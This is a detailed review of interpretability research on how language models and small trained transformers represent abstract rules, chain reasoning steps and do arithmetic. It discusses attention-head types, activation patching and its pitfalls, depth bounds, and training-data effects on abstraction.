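In the proposed account, abstraction on the ABA prompt begins in the early layers at the third token, the second "iac", where the query of a symbol abstraction head matches the key of the first "iac". The head copies a value that mostly encodes the earlier token's position in the example, with little information about which token it was. The hidden state at the third token then encodes a relation such as "same as the first item", which is what Yang and colleagues mean by the abstract variable A. In an ABB example, the relation would be "same as the second item". The idea comes from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose designers forced some attention values to be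 independent of the input tokens.

In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads work at the last caret, where the model produces its answer. They attend to the third token of both complete examples, collect the marks stored there, and predict that the missing token is also an A. In late layers, retrieval heads at the same position use this prediction to attend to the first item of the incomplete example and copy its token, "ks", as the answer.

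The patching results matched this order. Patches that changed the role took effect in early layers at the third token of each example, and in intermediate layers at the last position. Patches that changed the token took effect in later layers at the last position. The individual heads also attended to the positions the account predicts. For symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, the attention pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first.

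The symbolic induction heads take their name from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A symbolic version could match roles instead of tokens, finding an earlier place where the same role came just before. Yang and colleagues tested this with longer rules such as AABA and ABCB, and the results suggest that the heads instead look up the corresponding position in earlier examples. The heads' queries and keys mainly represented a token's position within its example (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) and represented the preceding role less well (0.33 and 0.29).

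### Traces of the original tokens

If heads represented pure roles, their outputs would be the same for "iac" and "ptest" whenever the two played the same role. Yang and colleagues compared head outputs across many prompts and correlated their similarities with two ideal patterns, one based only on roles and one based only on tokens. Symbol abstraction heads had a correlation of 0.56 with the role pattern and 0.24 with the token pattern. Symbolic induction heads were closer to pure roles, with correlations of 0.69 for roles and 0.03 for tokens. Retrieval heads matched the token pattern (0.35) better than the role pattern (0.11).

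The outputs of the abstraction heads thus keep some token identity, but part of each output could still depend only on the role. To check, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell A from B using one set of tokens and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right over 98% of the time for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing, so the role is clearly readable across vocabularies. In the first version of the paper, they conclude that the model probably only approximates the three-step procedure. They suggest that the leftover token information might explain why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about its form.

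### Removing the heads

To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues disabled heads of each type in order of their patching score. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, and had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. Disabling heads at random gave a similar result to the control.

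The studies of composing and synergistic heads lack this layer-matched control, which shows that depth alone doesn't explain why the high-scoring heads matter. Random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control, because the comparison heads were chosen for having the least effect in the patching test. The experiment also measured only the rule task, so the high-scoring heads may be just as important for other tasks.

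Yang and colleagues call the heads necessary and sufficient. They use "sufficient" to mean that changing a head's output shifts the response in the predicted direction. This is a much weaker claim than saying that these heads could solve the task without the rest of the model.

### Induction heads and function vectors

To check whether symbolic induction heads were already known under another name, Yang and colleagues first compared the patching scores with a standard measure of ordinary induction heads, which uses a random sequence repeated once. The correlation across all heads was only 0.13.

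However, that measure doesn't capture everything induction heads can do. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences in which the same tokens recur in several fixed orders, so the token after "c" depends on which order is in use. In small Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor. When the researchers disabled one earlier head that tracks the preceding token, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but lost almost all ability to choose those from the right context.

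This matters for the rule task because the last caret in the prompt also occurs earlier, just before the third token of each example. An induction head that used context to pick the right caret would attend to the same tokens as symbolic induction heads. The two would differ in whether they copy a role or a token. This comparison is an inference, and Saanum and colleagues doubt that their circuit is powerful enough to find abstract relations. Most of their context-sensitive heads also score high on the standard measure, so they are unlikely to be the symbolic induction heads.

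Symbolic induction heads overlap much more with function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues (2024), who introduced function vectors, start with prompts that contain mismatched examples, such as "house → cold, eagle → small". They insert a head's average output from intact prompts, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a head's effect and its symbolic induction score, and concluded that the two kinds of head are essentially the same set. In the version published at ICML, the correlations are 0.11 for ordinary induction heads and 0.86 for function-vector heads.

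The ICML version adds that symbol abstraction heads also help form function vectors. When Yang and colleagues measured the function-vector effect at the third token of each example instead of the last position, the effect correlated with symbol abstraction scores (0.47) but not with symbolic induction scores (0.06). The model may therefore build a description of the task within each example and combine these descriptions at the end of the prompt.

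In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tested how the stages depend on one another. Without examples, the model cannot know the rule, but injecting a function vector raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vector largely replaced the induction stage but worked only if the later retrieval stage was intact. This is better evidence that the stages form a sequence than the order of the layers alone. Wessel also found the three stages in three model families, even with too few examples for the models to be accurate. The causal effect of individual heads grew as much as eightfold between one example and ten, so more examples seem to strengthen an existing circuit.

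### Other models and harder tasks

The first version of the study covered a single model. For the ICML version, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and GPT-2 families, with up to ten examples per prompt. All except the GPT-2 models reached nearly perfect accuracy and had all three types of head in the expected order. The GPT-2 models performed poorly. They had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval, but very few symbol abstraction heads for the ABA rule and none for ABB. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 model has 2 billion, so size alone may not explain the difference. Separating size from training data requires training networks under controlled conditions, as Li and Webb did.

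Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks. In one, the prompt shows a change to a group of letters, such as "i j k" to "i j l", and the model has to apply the same change to other letters. In the other, the model completes word pairs that are either synonyms or antonyms. The three types of head again appeared in early, intermediate and late layers.

The answer to the letter task may contain a letter that isn't in the prompt, so the model can't solve the task just by copying a token. Patching showed that MLPs mattered mostly after the retrieval heads. The model apparently retrieves a letter, then uses MLPs to change it into the next or previous one. This fits the finding that MLPs are critical for arithmetic, where the model also has to compute the answer from retrieved items.

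The heads were not always the same across rules and tasks, though. Symbolic induction head scores for the ABA and ABB rules had a correlation of 0.54. For antonyms and synonyms, the correlation was −0.63, so the heads that helped most with one relation tended not to help with the other. Correlations between the tasks were modest, at 0.20 or less for symbol abstraction heads. The order of the operations across the layers generalizes more than the specific heads that perform them.

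### Early or middle abstraction

Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstract rules form in the middle layers, whereas symbol abstraction heads work in the early ones. These results differ partly because they concern different token positions. Zhang and colleagues look for the rule that determines the next token, which the model needs at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues also find that this information reaches the end of the prompt in intermediate layers. The symbol abstraction heads operate at earlier tokens, inside the completed examples.

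The two studies also use "abstract" differently. A symbol abstraction head marks the role of one token in one example, while the rule that Zhang and colleagues decode is a pattern shared by several examples. If forming a rule means combining the examples, both studies locate it in the interior of the network. But the patching results contradict the usual account if it means that the early layers process only words and that no relations form until the middle layers.

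Both groups studied Llama-3.1 8B, so a direct comparison would be easy. Researchers could train Zhang and colleagues' cross-vocabulary probes on the third token of each complete example and check whether the probes can decode the role from early layers.

The early start might also depend on the task. In these prompts, matching tokens are only two or four positions apart, counting the carets, and Lad and colleagues found that heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. Relations between distant words may form later.

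### The same relation in another format

A model may represent a rule the same way when the tokens change but differently when the format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. They presented each as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

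They ranked all the heads in two ways. The causal ranking used the standard test for function vectors, averaged over all the formats. The invariance ranking measured whether a head's outputs were more similar for prompts with the same relation than for other prompts, regardless of format. They call the sum of the most invariant heads' outputs a concept vector.

The function vectors depended heavily on question format. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. Multiple-choice prompts still formed their own cluster when the model had to answer with words, so the difference doesn't come only from answering with a letter. Concept vectors clustered by relation, though they also kept some information about the format. Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property, which partly guarantees the clustering.

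The 20 most causal heads and the 20 most invariant heads hardly overlapped. They had no heads in common in Llama 3.1 70B, one each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. But both kinds of head were most common in similar layers, so comparing only layers could easily make them look like a single mechanism.

In the 70B model, which has 5,120 heads, two random sets of 20 would almost never overlap either, so these numbers don't mean that the two sets exclude each other. Among the top 100 heads in each ranking, six appeared in both, compared with about two expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 28 appeared in both, compared with about ten by chance. The rankings are weakly related, but the heads with the strongest causal effect are usually not the most invariant ones.

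Opiełka and colleagues also checked whether patching within one format had favored heads specific to that format. They copied outputs from one format into another and again found function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. This check is more convincing for the open-ended formats, because the effects on multiple-choice targets were at most 0.02 in probability.

Their steering experiments provide an independent test. In one prompt for Llama 3.1 70B, the examples mixed antonyms with French translations and the last word was "salty". Without intervention, the model favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding the antonym function vector from English questions raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym function vector from French questions instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions made an opening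 bracket more likely. Concept vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

Across all relations, however, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. They also had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads might detect a relation that function-vector heads then apply, or that they might be a backup the model rarely needs.

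These findings are in tension with the correlation of 0.82. If symbolic induction heads are essentially function-vector heads, and function vectors depend on format, then symbolic induction heads may be less abstract than their name suggests. Neither group has tested this inference. Yang and colleagues changed the tokens in their rule task but kept the same caret layout, so their probes could not have detected a dependence on format. The tasks also differ, and a correlation across thousands of heads can be high even if a few important heads do not match. Presenting the ABA rule in sentences or as a multiple-choice question would show whether the same heads still represent A in the same way.

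### Filter heads

For at least one kind of task, a representation can both causally affect a model's output and transfer across formats. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items followed by a question, such as which one is a fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers attended to the item that fit the description. When the researchers copied these heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle, the model picked the fruit in the new list.

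Patching one head at a time often didn't change the answer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues searched for a set of heads to patch together. They found 79 filter heads, under 2% of the model's heads. Patching the queries of all 79 made the model choose the intended item in 86% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the same number of function-vector heads. Disabling these filter heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

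The queries also worked across languages and list formats. Heads found with questions about objects picked out people by profession almost as well (84%) but failed on words that rhyme (4%), so the heads seem to represent conditions on meaning specifically. The copied queries still worked in 80% of cases when the list in the original prompt contained no fruit, so they can't simply contain the answer.

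Opiełka and colleagues compared the outputs of heads, whereas these experiments patched queries, which determine where a head attends. The gap between causal and invariant heads may therefore depend on which part of a head researchers examine. Similarly, the queries of the retrieval heads in the rule task mainly represent roles, while their outputs represent tokens.

How the model solves the task depends heavily on whether the question comes before or after the list. If the question comes first, patching the filter heads has almost no effect. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result in that item's hidden states. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' hidden states so that only one item carried the stored result for a match, although it fit neither question. The model chose that item, provided they made the accompanying change at the end of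 the prompt in the early to middle layers. An account of stages that covers only the last token would therefore miss the comparisons made at each item when the question comes first.

### Where patching misleads

Patching can show that a component affects an answer, but it can also miss components that matter because other heads may compensate for the change, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues described. Sen Sharma and colleagues give this as one reason why patching single filter heads was too weak. For the same reason, concept-vector heads could still be a backup even though they showed no effect.

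The opposite error can occur when researchers patch only one direction in a vector instead of all of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Let a and b be the activations of one component on two prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

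patched b = b + (a·v − b·v) v

where a·v is the amount of a that lies along v. Now suppose that v is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, v = (u + w)/√2. The amount along u differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The amount along w is the same for both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed.

Suppose a has 4 along u, b has −4, and both have 0 along w. The difference along v is then 8/√2, so the patch adds 4u + 4w to b. Later layers are unaffected by the change along u but respond to the 4 along w, a value that neither prompt produced. The patch works even though the model doesn't use v to represent anything.

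Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in an MLP layer on the task of completing a sentence with the name that has not been repeated. They used a computer search to find an effective direction, and the result seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because their output weights ignore many directions in their internal activations. In the same task, they also found a direction that does represent the positions, which they confirmed with further experiments on how the model uses it.

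The head studies above avoid this error because they replace whole outputs or queries. A search for the most effective set of heads could still make a similar error by picking heads whose contributions normally cancel out. Accuracy dropped when Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the filter heads, which is evidence against this.

Even when patching correctly finds where information matters, that may not be the best place to change the model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, predicts correctly. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", then restored the original activations in a few neighboring layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. Separately, they edited the weights of one MLP layer to replace each fact with a false one.

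The correlation between the patching results and edit success was close to zero in most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for such edits. It should have been positive if facts were easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits achieved an average success score above 96% at every tested layer except the last.

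Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that edits of this kind are roughly equivalent to patching along a single direction. Like such patching, they can work by activating a pathway the model normally doesn't use, whether or not the layer stores the fact. By the same reasoning, the layer where a steering vector works best may not be the layer where the model normally identifies the task.

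## Networks trained from scratch on symbolic tasks

Patching can show which of Llama's heads affect an answer, but not why the model developed those heads. To study this, researchers train small networks on a single artificial task. They write the rules of the task, so they know the intermediate results of every problem. They also generate the training data and can retrain the network with one thing changed. Some of these networks are small enough that researchers can explain most of what the network does. But an artificial task may leave out whatever makes language models work as they do.

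### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes. A node can have two children, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the connections (edges) between parents and children, then gives the goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Its training data covered only a tiny fraction of possible trees, so it can't have memorized the answers.

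Suppose the root is node 1, its children are 3 and 5, and the correct path is 1 → 5 → 2 → 9 → 7. To write the first step, the network must determine in a single pass whether 3 or 5 leads to the goal, node 7. It works backward from the goal, which involves no choices because each node has only one parent, whereas working forward from the root would mean exploring both branches.

In layer 1, the head copies each parent's number to the position of its child, so the token for 7 in the edge 9 → 7 now carries both numbers. The same head copies the goal, 7, to the last position of the prompt. In layer 2, the head at the last position attends to the edge that ends in 7 and copies the parent, 9. The head in layer 3 attends to the edge that ends in 9 and copies 2, the head in layer 4 copies 5, and the head in layer 5 reaches the root. The network now has the whole path and outputs 5.

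Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. Each applies the same operation to the result of the layer below, so these layers carry out successive steps of one computation. In the usual account of language models, by contrast, each stage does a different kind of work.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the height the head was supposed to have reached. If the head passes on only that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. The network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges, the most that six layers can climb if the first one only prepares the edges.

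For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It uses positions that hold no other useful information, such as commas, as working memory. If the last position has found B → C → G and one of these positions has found A → E → B, the network can join them at B. Brinkmann and colleagues found that replacing the hidden states at these positions after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a considerable effect on longer ones. The last two layers also favor children of the current node that have children of their own, which is only an informed guess at the next step. Even in a network this small, a layer's role therefore depends on the problem.

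A network could also write out the backward path as text. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies this in one-layer transformers, which first write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. Following each edge toward the root then takes one token instead of one layer.

### How many layers a chain of steps needs

Joining partial paths can save far more layers than it does in this network. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, analyze a task made of repeated lookups. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", so the first lookup gives "b". Before that "b", the most recent "b" was followed by "c", so the second lookup gives "c". Finding the result of k lookups seems to require k steps, but a transformer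 can do it with

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 6 layers for 16 lookups and 11 for 1,000.

The network starts from every position at once. After each position has done one lookup, the 12th letter points to the 7th and the 7th points to the 5th. In the next layer, the 12th position can read the pointer stored at the 7th and jump directly to the 5th. All other positions do the same, so each now has the result of two lookups. Another layer gives four, and another gives eight. Assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, Sanford and colleagues also prove that transformers of limited width need depth that grows at least logarithmically with the number of lookups.

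The trained networks followed the formula closely. Networks with four, five and six layers learned to do up to 4, 8 and 16 lookups, respectively. Their attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results of the doubling method. A one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least k written tokens to do k lookups unless it is very wide, so for this task adding layers saves more steps than writing more text.

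Some arithmetic can be shortened in the same way. In ((4 + 9) × 3 − 5) × 2, adding 9 and then multiplying by 3 turns any x into 3x + 27. Subtracting 5 and then doubling turns any y into 2y − 10. A network could work out both formulas in parallel, combine them into 6x + 44, and then insert 4 to get 68. About ten rounds of merging would be enough for 1,000 such operations. This example doesn't show whether language models do anything similar.

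Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that logarithmic depth is enough for two more general problems. The first is tracking the state of a system that has a fixed set of states, such as which of three cups hides a ball after a series of swaps. The second is deciding whether two points in a graph (a set of points joined by edges) are connected. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers can solve either problem for inputs of every length. But 32 layers are enough for 107 swaps or a graph of 128 points, and 80 layers for 440,000 swaps or 2.1 billion points.

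*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies transformers that write out each move of a depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time and backtracks at dead ends until it finds the goal. To choose moves on dense graphs with N points, a one-layer transformer needs a size (number of heads × width × numerical precision) that grows with N², whereas a size of about N log N is enough with two layers. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten.

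Most of these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers to choose the next step toward a goal in a graph. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away. Networks trained on these graphs did poorly when they had to look further ahead, but networks trained on a balanced mix of distances became nearly perfect. For each point in the graph, these networks stored the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance they covered could double with each layer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger networks didn't help. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) likewise concludes that transformers learn the right algorithm only from the right data. Ma and Sojoudi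 prove that two-layer transformers can learn depth-first search from a suitable set of examples.

The number of layers a model uses therefore need not match the number of steps in a textbook solution. With doubling, an eight-step problem takes only one more layer than a four-step problem. The finding that pretrained models use about the same depth for easy and hard problems is weaker evidence against stepwise computation than it appears, because a difference of one or two layers is easy to miss.

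### What makes a network learn abstract roles

Symbol abstraction heads, which mark a token's role in a pattern, are rare in the GPT-2 models. The reason could be either the models' size or their training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out. Webb also worked on the study that discovered the heads in Llama.

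Most of their networks have the architecture of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Each prompt contains one complete example of a rule and the first two tokens of another. The tokens are numbered, but if they were words, "cat dog cat oil pig" should continue with "oil" under the rule ABA, and "cat dog dog oil pig" should continue with "pig" under the rule ABB.

The trained network had three symbol abstraction heads, all in layer 1. Li and Webb found them by patching between prompts that followed different rules but had the same third token. The heads attended from the third token to its earlier match, and their outputs were similar for all examples of the same rule, regardless of the tokens. The relation thus forms at the start of the network, earlier than in the usual account of language models, though this network doesn't first have to assemble words or work out grammar.

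When the small network applies the rule, its hidden state at the last position holds both tokens of the incomplete example, with "oil" in a part reserved for A and "pig" in a part reserved for B. Later layers rotate these parts if the rule is ABA and leave them unchanged if it is ABB, so the correct token ends up where the output layer can read it. The network does this without the induction and retrieval heads that Llama uses.

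To check this, Li and Webb trained linear probes to identify which of the two tokens was the correct answer on ABA prompts, then tested them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. In the first five layers, the probes always picked the token with the same role as in training, which is the wrong answer under the other rule. They switched over the next two layers, and from the eighth layer on they always picked the correct answer. This is consistent with a rotation, but it comes only from reading hidden states, whereas patching confirmed the abstraction heads.

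### The flip rate

To measure whether a network relies on abstract roles, Li and Webb tried to swap them. They averaged the hidden states at the third token over many ABA prompts and over matching ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the hidden state at that token in every layer l:

new h(l) = h(l) − average h(l) for ABA + average h(l) for ABB

They did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer the other rule requires. It should be high if the network stores the rule independently of the particular tokens.

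| What varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The network trained on 200 examples also failed on new prompts, so its low flip rate may only mean that it had memorized the examples. By contrast, the network trained with two rules and 100 tokens answered new prompts correctly but had a flip rate of only 5%. Li and Webb attribute such cases to a solution based on simple token statistics. A small vocabulary makes shortcuts more practical, since 50 tokens form only 2,450 ordered pairs, few enough to learn separately. With 10,000 tokens there are about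 100 million pairs, far more than the 2 million training prompts could cover.

Tokens that appear in only one role offer another shortcut. If "cat" is always an A during training, a network that receives "cat" in third place can infer ABA without comparing it to the other tokens. At every level of this bias, the networks were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that "cat" was always a B, heavily biased networks with 100 tokens failed. Networks with a large vocabulary could still handle the reversed prompts, even when every token had appeared in only one role during training. The flip rates for biased networks come from these reversed prompts, so they partly reflect the same failure.

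A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network has no abstract roles. The method adds the same vector to every prompt, so it would miss a rule that the network encodes less uniformly.

The flip rates for vocabulary size and number of rules were measured when accuracy first reached 95%. With small vocabularies, they rose sharply if training continued long after that. With 50 tokens, the full-size network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rate caught up only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A network with two layers and two heads per layer already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution. For this simple task, then, abstract roles don't require a large network. GPT-2's architecture probably doesn't explain its lack of abstraction heads, since the same architecture developed them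 when trained on suitable data.

### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might help it represent roles. One version used separate MLP weights for each token position, and another used the same vector as query, key and value. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. A third version used a small neural network to compare tokens, instead of multiplying queries and keys, and reached about 90%.

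Finally, they trained a network made only of MLP layers, with no attention. It received all the token vectors joined into one long vector, so it did not need to move information between positions. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Token bias lowered its flip rate much as it did the transformer's. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

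The result for the MLP network is harder to interpret. In the transformer, the swap changes only the third token's hidden state. The MLP network has no separate hidden state for each token, so the swap changes the vector for the whole prompt, which may also encode which of the last two tokens to output. The flips show that the network has a rule signal that works across tokens, but not that the network marks the third token as an A or a B. Li and Webb acknowledge that nobody knows how such a network implements the mechanism.

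A similar pattern appeared on a second task, in which "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should continue with "tall". The network gives each person and their attribute a shared label, such as "first pair", and the intervention swaps the labels. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger ones. It fell from 100% without token bias to 44% with full bias. An MLP network again reached 100%.

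These experiments show that two networks can both answer familiar prompts correctly even if swapping an abstract role changes the answer in only one of them. Networks with the same abstraction heads can also differ in the rest of the computation. Sawant and Krejčí describe a basic premise of this research, the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Llama and the small network had very different training data, so the difference between them doesn't refute the hypothesis. But finding abstraction heads in a new model would not show how its later layers apply the rule. Li and Webb suspect that induction and retrieval heads may form only if a network trains on more rules, with more uncertainty about which one applies.

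### A shortcut that survives training

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) follows a 12-layer transformer as it learns to read simple programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the model has to give the value of z. Each program has 17 lines, many of them irrelevant, and finding the answer can take up to four steps.

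Learning went through three phases. At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network learned to pick the digit in the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose to over 99.9%, and the network could follow chains wherever they started.

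Wu and colleagues traced the final mechanism by changing the digit at the start of a chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. In the example, the value 8 moves to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the question. The first step happens mainly in layers 6 and 7, and the next steps in layers 7 to 9. Heads in layer 11 then deliver the answer. The network uses one head in layer 8 in both the second and third steps. In four-step programs, however, the trace disappears partway along the chain even though the network answers correctly, so the account is incomplete for the longest chains.

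Wu and colleagues also found that the hidden states encode values and variable names separately, with one small set of directions for the digit and another for the name. Swapping only the digit directions between programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%.

The network kept the first-line shortcut throughout training. When the answer is in the first line, the network often copies it to the last position in layer 1. At the end of training, patching the last position just after layer 1 still changed the answer in over 80% of such programs. The slower mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would be wrong. Averaging over all programs would mix answers that arrive in the first layers with answers that arrive near the last layer, and the resulting curve could suggest a stage that exists in neither case.

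### Several explanations for one network

A small network may have more than one successful explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "either input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for an exhaustive search.

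They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations that fit their activations, and found 536 on average.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that might carry them out. A part counted as a match only if changing its activations always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so an interchange experiment of the kind researchers use on language models would have confirmed either one.

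The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Language models learn many more tasks, which may limit the ambiguity, but their much larger size may increase it.

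The account of the tree-climbing network may still be right. The replacement test shows that it predicts which changes are harmless, but another account could pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. If the aim is to understand how it works, they suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for the parts that an explanation leaves out or requiring it to pass several kinds of test. They acknowledge that large transformers may not have this problem, but argue that researchers have to demonstrate this.

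## Swapping activations on arithmetic and word problems

Large language models are too big to search exhaustively, as researchers can do with tiny networks, but arithmetic gives researchers some of the same control. They can change one number or operation in a question and know exactly how the answer should change, which makes arithmetic well suited to activation patching.

### Moving the operands and computing the result

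In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used this method on GPT-J and three other models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. A typical question was "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They ran a model on two questions with different numbers, then copied the output of a single attention module or MLP at one token from one run into the other, repeating this for each token.

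In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the first layer's MLP mattered at the operands, the numbers in the question. At the last token, attention mattered most in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention carries the operands to the last token, where later MLPs compute the result.

A late MLP could also affect the answer just by passing on the operands. To test this, the researchers patched activations between questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching should still disrupt the answer if the component carries an operand, because the model may end up adding 25 and 18, but should change nothing if it carries only the result. In this test, the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while attention mattered in much the same layers as before.

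The late MLPs' share was also much smaller on tasks without arithmetic, at 8.7% when GPT-J only had to find a number in the question and 4.2% when it recalled facts. In layer 19, half of the 400 most important neurons for sums written in digits were also among the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap with fact recall was about 10%, the level expected by chance, so two tasks can depend on the same layer without sharing a computation.

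Training can create this late activity. Pythia 2.8B showed little of it on questions with three operands. After Stolfo and colleagues finetuned the model on such questions, its accuracy reached about 40%, and the late MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

### A model that can add and one that can't

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which solved 79% of the study's harder additions, such as 306 + 136, with GPT-2 XL, which solved none. The study applied the logit lens twice in every layer, once after attention and once after the MLP.

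In GPT-NeoX-20B, the predictions after attention differed greatly from those after the MLPs. After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, numbers received 87 to 99% of the probability. Each operand was the top prediction after some layer's attention in nearly half the prompts, but neither appeared among the top predictions after an MLP. The correct sum emerged after the MLPs around layers 35 to 40 and became a confident prediction only in layer 44, the last. With operands and results below 100, it emerged as early as layer 26. In GPT-2 XL, the predictions after attention and after the MLPs were similar, and the operands appeared after both. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the division of labor between attention and MLPs seems crucial for arithmetic.

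The contrast comes from only two models, one better at arithmetic and one weaker, and both are old. They also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that the division of labor causes the better arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar division in four other models that could answer their questions, but they didn't compare them with a weak model.

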